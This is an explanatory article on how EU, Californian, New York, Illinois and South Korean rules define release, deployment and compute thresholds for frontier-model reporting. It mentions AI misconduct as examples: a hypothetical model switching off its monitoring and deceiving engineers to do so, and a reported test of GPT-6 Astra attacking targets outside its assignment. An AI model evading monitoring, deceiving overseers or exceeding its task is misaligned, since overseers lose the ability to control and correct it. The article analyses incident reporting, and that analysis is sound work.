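# When an AI Model Counts as Released or Deployed: Definitions and Thresholds in Incident and Compute Reporting

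## Why reporting rules must say when a model is released

Since 2025, several governments have required the companies that build the largest AI models to report on them to a public authority or to the public. Some reports cover basic facts about the model, such as its existence, its developer and its size, while others cover things that went wrong. Every reporting regime, whether a law, a regulation or a voluntary scheme, has to specify which models it covers and the day a duty begins. Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have made different choices on these points. "Release" is the everyday word for making a model available outside the organisation that developed it, but most of the duties depend on other terms, such as "deploy" in California and "placing on the market" in the EU.

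A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A Californian developer begins training a very large model in January and finishes on 1 March. On 10 March its engineers start using the model to write code. On 20 March, while only staff have access, the model switches off part of the software that monitors it, and an engineer notices two days later. On 1 April a dozen outside specialists get access to look for dangerous behaviour. On 1 May three companies, one of them German, begin paying for the model, and on 1 June anyone with a browser can open an account.

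The model has more than one plausible release date. A newspaper would probably give 1 June, but by then the German customer has used the model for a month and the testers for two. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, does not fully settle the date. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model, and the report must include the model's "release date". The statute defines "deploy" but not "release". Selling access on 1 May looks like deployment, so the report is due by then, but the developer could plausibly give either 1 May or 1 June as the release date.

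Some reporting duties arise before any of these release dates. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI models, a provider whose model crosses the EU's size threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that the model will cross it. A developer that plans to serve European customers could therefore have to notify the Commission in January or February, before the model is finished. The event of 20 March may be reportable in California if it is serious enough, even though nobody outside the company could use the model yet.

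### Models and systems

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. SB 53 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who copies the file of weights has, for most purposes, copied the model.

A system is what people use. According to a passage in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model is an essential part of a system but becomes one only with further components, such as a user interface. A chat website is a system with a model inside it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, is usually a system too. The European Commission's service desk for the Act says that an agent typically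 contains at least one general-purpose model, and that it counts as a system because it will normally have some interface.

This matters for release because a developer can offer the same model with or without the surrounding product. The German firm in the example might connect its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API, a way for one program to send requests to another), while the public sees only the chat website. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system, such as the chat website, and puts that system on the market, the model also counts as being on the market, and the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems.

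American and Korean lawmakers distinguish less sharply between models and systems. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", so the two terms overlap. South Korea's duties for the largest AI apply to systems, which it identifies by the computing used to train them. A developer with one model in four products might therefore have to report one item in one country and four in another, depending on how the authorities interpret their terms.

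### Training, fine-tuning and FLOP

Training sets a model's weights. In the most common form, a computer gives the model a piece of text with part of it hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the computer shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

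Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, generally on less data chosen for a narrower purpose. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Developers also fine-tune their own models, before and after customers get them, so "the model" in the example may be several slightly different versions. Under Recital 97, modification or fine-tuning can produce a new model, so regimes need a way to distinguish a new model from an adjusted old one.

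Training compute measures the work of making a model as the total number of arithmetic steps it took. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values.

These laws count the total number of operations used to train a model, which is easily confused with the number a chip performs per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 8.64 × 10^20 in ten days (864,000 seconds), and a thousand such chips perform 8.64 × 10^23. Chips half as fast would reach the same total in twenty days. (Real totals are lower because chips spend some of their time waiting for data.) Even specialists confuse the total with a speed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the figure in South Korea's decree as operations per second, while the law firm Cooley's *South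 Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it as the cumulative compute used in training. Cooley's reading fits the way other countries write such rules.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network without anyone directing it. But nobody fully knows a new model's abilities. The EU's lawmakers acknowledged this in the AI Act's preamble (*Recital 111*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), writing that people may better understand the full range of a model's capabilities once it is on the market or in users' hands. A rule that waited for proof of dangerous ability would therefore tend to cover models only after the public had them.

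A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to plan for the machines and electricity. California's SB 53 can therefore define a frontier developer to include a company that has begun training and intends to use enough compute, as well as one that has finished. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders could verify it. A compute threshold works well for advance notice and fairly well for simplicity, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer keeps the records.

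Compute is only a stand-in for a model's ability. Better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a threshold that picks out the most capable models one year may miss some the next. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" and provides for adjusting the threshold and adding benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above it. Crossing the threshold brings a model to the regulator's notice, but the provider can then argue that the model does not belong in that group. SB 53 has no comparable way to add or remove a single model. Its department recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to make them, so the count of operations comes much closer to settling whether a model is covered in California than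 it does in the EU.

### Compute reports and incident reports

A compute report discloses that a model exists and exceeds a certain size. The EU's notification is the clearest example. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request, though some open-source models are exempt.

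California's transparency report is compute reporting only in a loose sense. Compute determines which developers must publish one, but they do not have to state the number of operations, so readers learn that a model is above the threshold and may never learn by how much. The report must give the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with large revenues must also summarize their risk assessments.

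In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, regardless of when the model was released. The reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use, meaning use by the developer itself. The legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but the duty it wrote is wider, since the internal-use item makes sense only if an incident can happen before deployment, as on 20 March in the example. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same four items.

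The two kinds of report also reach different readers. Developers publish California's transparency reports on their websites. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services gives the public an annual account that combines the incidents and leaves out the names. In the EU, providers of models in the highest risk class report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. People outside government would often be unable to match an incident to a model and its release date.

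### The regimes and their dates

Five laws supply most of the material for comparison. Three of them already apply and two begin on 1 January 2027.

| Regime | Applies from | Later dates that matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Enforcement since 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | First annual public summary of incidents due from 1 January 2027 |
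| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | First annual report by the supervising office due from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's entry needs the most care because the Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) changed some of them. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, while those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). For the first year, the Commission promised to work with providers that had signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, and not to hold incomplete compliance against them. That year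 has ended, and Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Under the EU rules, the release date can also change a provider's compliance deadline by two years. A provider that first put a model on the European market on 1 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. If it had waited until 3 August, the duties would have applied immediately.

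South Korea's AI law is in force. But the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that the ministry in charge is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, unless an AI system has caused serious harm, such as loss of life.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois nearly agree on which models count and what it means to deploy one, but a company reporting an incident still has to meet more than one deadline. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, which brought its main definitions into line with California's. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in large part on the other two laws. Lawyers disagree about how much the similarity matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois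 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and describes them as a de facto national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), written before Illinois acted, calls New York's law "another unique state standard" and points out that it requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

### What each regime has to settle

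The invented developer would need answers to five questions before it could fill in its calendar. In the EU, some of the answers come from the Commission's guidelines. These are not legally binding, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them.

- Who has access? On 10 March it was staff, on 1 April a dozen testers, on 1 May three customers. A rule has to pick the point at which the circle is wide enough.
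- What is the access for? The testers and the customers may send their requests to the same model through the same API. Only the purpose separates them.
- From when does the duty run? It could start with the training run, with the first outside user, or with the law's own date of application if the model is older. If the developer fine-tunes the model in July, it also has to know whether everything begins again.
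- Above what size does the rule apply, and which operations count towards it? The January training run plainly does. The July fine-tuning is less obvious, particularly if a customer carried it out.
- After what event must the developer report an incident? The model interfered with its monitoring on 20 March, and nobody was hurt. Whether that is reportable depends on how a law treats a warning sign that has not yet led to harm.

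## Access and purpose tests: who can use the model, and what for

Many reporting duties begin once someone outside the developer can use the model. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU all start from that idea, but outside testers complicate it. A specialist who tries to make a model misbehave has access to it, yet few people would call that a release. California and New York therefore consider why the developer gave testers access. The EU's main definition has no such exception and relies on commercial supply, so the same preview can be dated differently under EU law.

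### California's definition of "deploy"

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access that a developer gives "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This definition determines when the transparency report is due.

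Making a model available is something the developer does, whatever the customer does next. If a customer receives a password on 1 May and sends its first request on 9 May, the developer deployed the model on 1 May. The definition has no price in it, so a free trial counts as much as a paid contract. Theft should not count, because a developer whose weights a hacker copies has not made them available to anyone. (The law covers some thefts through incident reporting instead.)

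The definition refers to "a third party", so one is enough. The Californian developer in the earlier example has three paying customers on 1 May, so the model already counts as deployed when the website opens to the public on 1 June.

SB 53 does not define "third party", which matters most for developers that belong to a larger group. If a sister company starts using the model, a lawyer could argue that it is a third party because it is a separate company, or that a group with one owner is still using its own model. The statute defines an "affiliate" as a person under common control with another, but it uses that term to add up a group's revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. The definition of "deploy" does not mention affiliates. It is also unclear whether contractors who work inside the developer's offices are third parties.

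The four activities in the definition cover the usual ways of supplying a model. A chat website or an API makes it available for use, and a service that lets customers fine-tune it makes it available for modification. Posting the weights for download makes it available for copying. The German firm that connects its own program to the model is combining it with other software. The definition joins the four activities with "or", so any one of them suffices. A developer that sends its weights to a cloud company two weeks before launch, so that engineers there can install them, has therefore arguably made the model available to a third party for copying before any customer can log in. The developer might answer that the cloud company is only working on its behalf, but the definition does not settle whether that makes a difference.

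The exception for testers covers developing or evaluating "the frontier model", which most naturally means the model that the developer is handing over. An outside laboratory that uses a finished model to grade a different one would not obviously qualify. The word "primary" allows for other purposes alongside the main one. The relevant purpose seems to be the developer's reason for giving access, since the sentence describes making the model available, not what the recipient does with it.

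Under California's SB 53, use by the developer's own staff is not deployment. The definition requires a third party, and another part of the law refers to the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", which would make little sense if internal use already counted as deployment.

### The undefined "release date"

The closest SB 53 comes to explaining "release date" is a separate requirement that large developers describe how they protect "unreleased model weights". A company that sells access through an API keeps the weights on its own servers, so they can stay unreleased for years while millions of people use the model. Releasing weights and deploying a model are therefore different events under the statute, and "release date" could plausibly mean the day of deployment, the day of general availability or, for a downloadable model, the day the file went online.

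If the developer treats 1 June as its release date, the deadline means it has to predict that date in the report it publishes on 1 May. Launches slip, and the provisions on transparency reports don't require the developer to correct a date that turns out to be wrong. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. These prohibitions probably don't cover an inaccurate launch date.

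Developers can meet the reporting duty with a system card, the technical document many already publish with a new model. Anyone collecting release dates from these cards would need to note which event each company counted as the release.

### New York's two definitions, and Illinois

The State of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators first passed it, used a wider test. A developer deployed a frontier model when it used the model itself or made it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". Under that definition, the model would have counted as deployed when the engineers start writing code with it on 10 March, seven weeks before the first customer gets access.

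The bill had exceptions for training or developing the model, for evaluating it "or other frontier models", and for complying with federal or state law. These were broader than California's in one way, because they plainly allowed a developer to use one model to test another. But only the evaluation exception mentioned other models, so engineers who used a finished model to help build its successor might have been deploying the finished model.

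That bill also attached stricter rules to deployment. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place, and it could not deploy the model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the definition included the developer's own use, these rules would have applied even to a model used only inside the company.

The version that the governor signed in March 2026 dropped the developer's own use from the definition. The current definition, as restated by IRMI, a publisher of reference material on insurance and risk, matches California's, including the exception for access whose primary purpose is development or evaluation. Gluck's side-by-side table for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also marks the key terms of the two laws as identical. New York's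 transparency report must also include a release date, and IRMI's list of the Act's definitions doesn't include "release" either.

The two states share a definition, but New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's definition has no geographical limit. Gluck points out that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California. A developer that refused all Californian customers could still deploy a model under California's definition by selling to one company in Texas.

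New York's registration requirement also applies before deployment. According to IRMI, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A large developer that trains a frontier model in New York without giving anyone else access would therefore need to register, even though its transparency report is not yet due.

Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled largely on the California and New York laws, which suggests that one outside user will be enough to count as deployment there too, and that access for testers will not count. The exact wording is worth checking before relying on this, because adding "to use a frontier model" to a similar definition in New York's bill moved the deployment date by weeks.

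### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's test comes from product law, and it takes three definitions to reach a date. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set them out together:

- Making a model available on the market means supplying it, paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity" so that others can use or distribute it in the Union.
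- Placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time.
- The provider is whoever develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives their date as 18 July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, since they conflict with the Commission's page and the contents the firm describes match the 2025 text. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines when necessary, so a later edition could change the examples below.

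*Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, by the law firm Weil, describes supply as making a model available to others in the EU, not necessarily by selling it. The Commission's examples fall into three groups. Some customers get remote access through an API or a cloud computing service. Others get a copy, whether as a software library, a download from a public repository, a physical copy or an installation on their own servers. The rest get a product that contains the model, such as a chatbot on a website or an app from an app store.

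None of these examples includes a minimum number of users, and a provider can copy a model onto the infrastructure of a single customer. So the Californian developer places its model on the Union market on 1 May, when the German company begins paying for API access. The developer also deploys the model under California's law on that date. If the German company had waited until June, the two dates would have differed.

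Each example also refers to the first time a model is made available. A developer that offers an API in May, a chatbot in June and an app in July has placed the model on the market once, in May. The developer's location does not matter, although a provider from outside the Union must normally appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market. If one company develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the company that runs the repository.

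The remaining example on the list is a model that a company uses for certain internal processes and never supplies to anyone. It is part of a wider debate about whether the Act applies to models that stay in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) discusses that question in light of an incident involving OpenAI's internal research model.

"In the course of a commercial activity" is the vaguest part of the definition. A free model can qualify, but the phrase does seem to exclude some academic work. When the European Commission set its size criterion for general-purpose models, it discounted several smaller models that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The phrase is harder to apply when a university laboratory posts a large model online and a thousand companies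 download it. The Commission requires a case-by-case assessment and refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules.

### Research and prototypes under Article 3(63)

The definition of placing on the market has no exception for evaluation. The nearest equivalent is in Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model and then excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". (Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in an analysis of internal use, similarly leaves out testing before a model reaches the market.)

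This exclusion works differently from California's. A Californian developer can argue that testers' access is not deployment because they are evaluating the model. Under Article 3(63), a purpose such as research keeps a model outside the definition only until the developer places it on the market. The article does not specify whether giving the model to testers counts as placing it on the market, so the reader has to go back to the definition of supply.

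Suppose two German companies test the model in April. The developer pays the first, a security firm, to attack the model for two weeks under a contract that forbids any other use. The firm is selling the developer a service, so it would be a stretch to say the developer is supplying it with a model for use on the market. The developer gives the second, a consultancy, a free preview in the hope of useful comments, and the consultancy uses it to write reports for its clients. Here the developer has supplied a model for use in the Union, because the definition covers free supply and courting a future customer looks commercial. The Commission's list contains no example of a closed test, so both answers are interpretations of the definition, not settled law.

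Article 3(63) is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission of the largest models, because a provider may have to notify before training ends, when the model may not yet count as a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's FAQ on its guidelines suggests an answer by referring to models "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a developer that plans to sell its model in the Union must notify early, while one that is building a pure research model need not. The duty then depends largely on the provider's plans, which can change.

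### Keeping a model out of the Union

Another company's decision can also determine when a non-EU developer's model enters the EU market. Suppose the Californian company sells API access to a Brazilian software firm on 1 May and has no European customers. On 1 September the Brazilian firm starts selling lawyers in France a legal research tool that contains the model. The European Commission considers the model to be on the Union market from 1 September. The Californian company is the model's provider and has to meet a provider's duties.

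The Californian company can avoid this by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use on the Union market, including building it into systems intended for the Union. If the Brazilian firm goes ahead despite that exclusion, it becomes the provider of the model. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) likewise says that a downstream company that disregards the prohibition takes on the model provider's obligations.

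The Brazilian firm would not expect this and would struggle to comply. A provider must, among other things, document the model's training and testing and publish a summary of the training content. A customer with only API access knows very little about either. In practice, the firm would have to get the information from the Californian company, which excluded the Union partly to avoid producing it, or withdraw the tool.

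The passage on exclusion does not prescribe particular wording. The obvious way to exclude the Union is a licence term that bars distribution and use there, and silence is plainly not enough. It is less clear what happens if the developer includes the term but ignores obvious signs that customers are breaking it. The rule helps only if the model is first supplied outside the Union. A developer that sells directly to a German customer has placed its model on the Union market and cannot undo that with a clause in its terms of service.

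California's definition has no territorial limit, since making a model available to a third party anywhere satisfies it. A developer can postpone its European date by keeping the model out of Europe, but it has no equivalent way to postpone its Californian date.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages, which makes it a useful case to run through each definition. Outside testers came first. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had examined a version from before the release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. (Those are programs that detect and block requests for help with hacking.)

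On 3 September a limited set of organisations received access to the model. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it would be available "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and through OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

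The comparison below assumes that Astra is above every relevant compute threshold and applies the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force.

| Law | Date for Astra | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 3 September | Whether cloud companies had a copy earlier, and which date to report as the "release date" |
| New York, 2025 bill | Before 3 September | The day OpenAI's staff first used the model for ordinary work |
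| New York, current Act | 3 September | As in California, plus the connection to New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably 3 September | Whether the exact wording differs from California's |
| EU AI Act | 3 September or some days later | Whether any of the first organisations received it on the Union market |

In California the institute's tests fall within the exception, because OpenAI gave it access to evaluate Astra. The organisations that got access on 3 September are third parties, and OpenAI presented that day as the start of the rollout, so it would have been hard to argue that their access was mainly for evaluation. The transparency report was therefore due by 3 September, even though most ChatGPT subscribers did not have access yet. OpenAI could defend either 3 September or the later day when the model became generally available as the "release date".

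The number of organisations does not affect that answer. The date would have been the same if OpenAI had started with one bank.

The 2025 version of New York's bill would have produced an earlier deployment date. Staff at an AI company typically use a new model before customers do, and some of that use is ordinary work, such as drafting documents. The first day of that work would have counted as deployment. OpenAI might be able to reconstruct the date from its logs, but a journalist or regulator could not get it from a launch announcement.

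For the EU, the institute's tests are irrelevant whatever their purpose, because the United Kingdom is outside the Union. The date therefore depends on where the first organisations and their users were. If one of those organisations was a French company using the model for its business, for example, OpenAI placed Astra on the Union market on 3 September. If all of them were American, it did so when the first European subscriber or API customer got access, unless one of the Americans had already put the model into a product for European users. A gap of a few days is unlikely to matter much for Astra, but it could have mattered a great deal a year earlier, when providers had two extra years to comply if they launched before 2 August 2025.

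If the small group with full cyber capabilities got access on or after 3 September, it does not affect Astra's deployment date under Californian law, because OpenAI had already deployed the model by then. But if OpenAI had given such a group access on 1 August, with the ordinary version following in September, the deadline for the transparency report would have depended on what the group was for.

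### When a preview stops being an evaluation

Suppose three of the dozen specialists who get access on 1 April are security consultants. The developer calls them trusted testers in their agreement and requires a short report every month. By 10 April they are using the model for paid work, looking for weaknesses in their clients' networks. They still send the reports, which the developer finds useful.

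California's exception covers giving outsiders a model for real work if the developer's primary purpose was evaluation. Legislators did not say how to identify a primary purpose or what counts as evaluation. Real work is often the best test of a model, since a consultant using it on a live network can find faults that prepared exercises miss. A developer could therefore say sincerely that it gave outsiders the model to see how it performs in real work, but it could say the same about a free trial for 100,000 people.

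Several facts would help a regulator decide whether the consultants' access counts as evaluation or deployment. Evaluation is more plausible if the developer pays the consultants than if they pay the developer. It is also more plausible if a contract bars them from using the results commercially, if there is a fixed end date, or if records show that the developer changed the model after reading their reports. A waiting list, a price and a sales team suggest deployment. None of these facts is in the statute, and a court might weigh them differently.

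One way to combine these tests is to ask what the developer would do if the consultants stopped sending reports. A developer that gave access in order to evaluate its model would end the arrangement, or at least complain, while one that mainly wanted customers would let the consultants carry on. By that standard, the three consultants are testers in early April and may well be customers by May, if the developer has stopped reading their reports. This change is hard to detect because it happens gradually inside a company, with no event from which anyone, perhaps including the developer, could tell that the transparency report is now due.

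The other definitions would treat the consultants more strictly. The exceptions in New York's 2025 bill did not include the word "primary". The bill exempted access for evaluation, but a developer that knew the consultants were also serving clients would have had trouble arguing that the client work was evaluation. In the EU, the developer's reason for giving access matters less than whether it supplied the model commercially. If one of the consultants works in Munich, the developer probably placed the model on the Union market in April. The preview could then fall after the European date but before the Californian one.

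### Arguments over the exception

One reason to exempt testers is that outside evaluation needs to happen before deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report no later than deployment, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If giving evaluators access counted as deployment, the developer would have to describe the outside evaluation before it had happened. The problem would have been worse under New York's 2025 bill, which barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Without an exemption, outsiders could not have tested a suspect model until the developer had decided it was safe, even though testing is a large part of how developers determine that.

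According to The Next Web, the UK institute found that Astra, with the classifiers off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs. Ordinary customers could not have run this test because their version came with its safeguards on. If a law had attached public filing duties to the institute's access, OpenAI would have had a reason to grant that access later or to fewer people. However, the results appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after the first organisations had access. An exception for testers makes testing before release easier, but it does not ensure that anybody outside the company learns the results before release.

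The argument against this exception is that the developer judges its own purpose. It does not have to tell anyone when a test begins, and the exception does not limit the number of testers or the length of the test. A company that wants to delay publishing its risk assessments by three months can call its early customers testers. The California Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "deploy", even though a developer's private purpose is harder for an outsider to check than almost anything in those three definitions.

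California requires developers to report a critical safety incident whether or not they have deployed the model, so a developer that stretches the exception can delay its transparency report but must still report such an incident. According to Gluck's comparison, the state also protects staff responsible for managing the risk of these incidents who report their employer to the attorney general in the reasonable belief that it has broken the law. New York's Act has no equivalent protection, though its maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, against $1 million per violation in California. Gluck's summary describes California's penalties as applying to large developers, so a smaller company that mislabelled a preview would break the rule on transparency reports without facing that fine.

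The objection justifies tightening the exception but not abolishing it, since abolition would bring back the problem of sequence. The simplest fix would be to have developers report two dates, the first outside access of any kind and the first access that was not for development or evaluation. A two-week gap would look ordinary, but readers could question an eight-month gap with hundreds of "testers" in between, which the published record does not currently let them do. Adding a date would be little extra work for large developers, who already have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but smaller frontier developers do not have to mention evaluators at all.

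## Timing tests: when duties start and when a changed model counts as new

Outside access settles the date for only some of a developer's duties. Others begin earlier, in one case before training has started, and some begin again when somebody changes the model. In the EU and California the main duties fall in roughly this order:

| Event | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training planned | Provider notifies the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP | No duty yet |
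| Training begun | The model's "lifecycle" starts | A developer that intends to pass 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer; a large one needs a published safety framework |
| Threshold crossed | Provider notifies if it has not already done so; duties for models with systemic risk apply | The model is now a frontier model on any reading |
| Internal use | Usually nothing new, though some internal uses may count as placing on the market | Large developers review risks before "extensive" use and send the state regular summaries |
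| First outside access | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content, if this is supply on the Union market | Transparency report, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation |
| Incident discovered | Report without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | Report to the state, whether or not the developer has deployed the model |
| Model changed | Provider updates its documents; an outside modifier may become a provider | New transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified" version |

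New York's disclosure statement belongs near the top of the list, because a large developer needs it before development begins.

SB 53 alone uses several of these triggers. Deployment triggers the transparency report, but the incident duty, in AGORA's copy of the text, covers any incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If the Californian developer in the running example decided in April never to sell its model, it would not have to produce a transparency report, but as a large developer it would have to keep sending the state summaries of the risks from internal use. California could also receive an incident report about a model the public has never heard of.

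### Notifying the Commission before training ends

The EU's notification can come first because it depends partly on what the provider knows. The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives a provider two weeks to notify from the day its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or from the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission marks no change to this article from the 2026 amendments.

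In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate the model's total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life.

Suppose the running example's model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, spread evenly over the 59 days from 1 January to the end of February, or about 2 × 10^24 a day. The model passes the EU's threshold on 5 January and California's on 19 February. But if the company's planners finish their estimate on 10 December, the EU notification is due by 24 December, a week before training starts and more than four months before the German customer begins paying.

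The rules are less clear about how sure the provider has to be. The Act refers to a threshold that the provider knows it will meet. The guidelines set a lower bar, since a provider may have to notify once it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The European Commission's enforcement notice, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, again refers to knowledge, requiring providers to notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Consider a company that has reserved enough machines for 2 × 10^25 operations but will stop at 8 × 10^24 if the early results are poor. It may think it will probably complete the full run without knowing that it will. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which standard applies.

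A cautious company would notify anyway. The notification has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached that estimate, which is not much work for a company that has just planned the run. Providers send it through EU SEND, which keeps submissions confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One drawback is that Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the company cancels the run. Another is that the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, although it has to protect confidential business information.

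The notification can also come after release. A provider might launch a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, later fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^24, and so cross the threshold while customers are already using it. The date of a notification alone therefore does not show whether the model was planned, partly trained or already released.

A provider that contests the systemic-risk label has the extra duties from the moment its model meets the threshold. The duties continue if the European Commission rejects its argument, and end when the provider hears the decision if the Commission accepts it. So if the company in the example crossed the threshold on 5 January and won its argument on 20 February, it would have had to assess and reduce systemic risks for more than six weeks. When the Commission, on its own initiative, designates a model that is below the threshold as posing systemic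 risk, the duties start on the day it informs the provider.

The rule also applied to providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model when the law took effect on 2 August 2025 and meant to put it on the market afterwards. They had two weeks from that date to notify.

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to report all the large runs they plan to start within a fixed period, such as the next six months. Such a rule would capture some plans that are later dropped, but it would let the regulator expect a filing from every developer on a known date, even from those with no runs planned. Under the EU's rule, when a company files nothing, no one outside the company can tell whether it has no large run planned or has missed its deadline.

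### Half-trained models in California

SB 53 covers a developer before it clearly covers the developer's model. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The company in the example is therefore a frontier developer from 1 January, but its model is still below the threshold at the end of 9 February, with about 8.1 × 10^25 operations.

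Suppose that on 10 February engineers try out an intermediate version on some coding tasks, and it deceives them in order to switch off part of their monitoring. If the same thing happened on 1 March and seriously increased the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report it. On 10 February, however, the company could argue that SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that this model had not yet passed that threshold. The statute merely encourages reports about other foundation models.

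The best answer to that argument is that the definition of a frontier developer refers to someone who has *started* training a frontier model, so the legislators were apparently willing to use the term for a model still in training. They also defined catastrophic risk to include risk from a frontier model's "development", which would be odd if the law only covered a model near the end of that process. A defender of the literal reading could reply that people talk about starting to build a house without meaning that the foundations are already a house.

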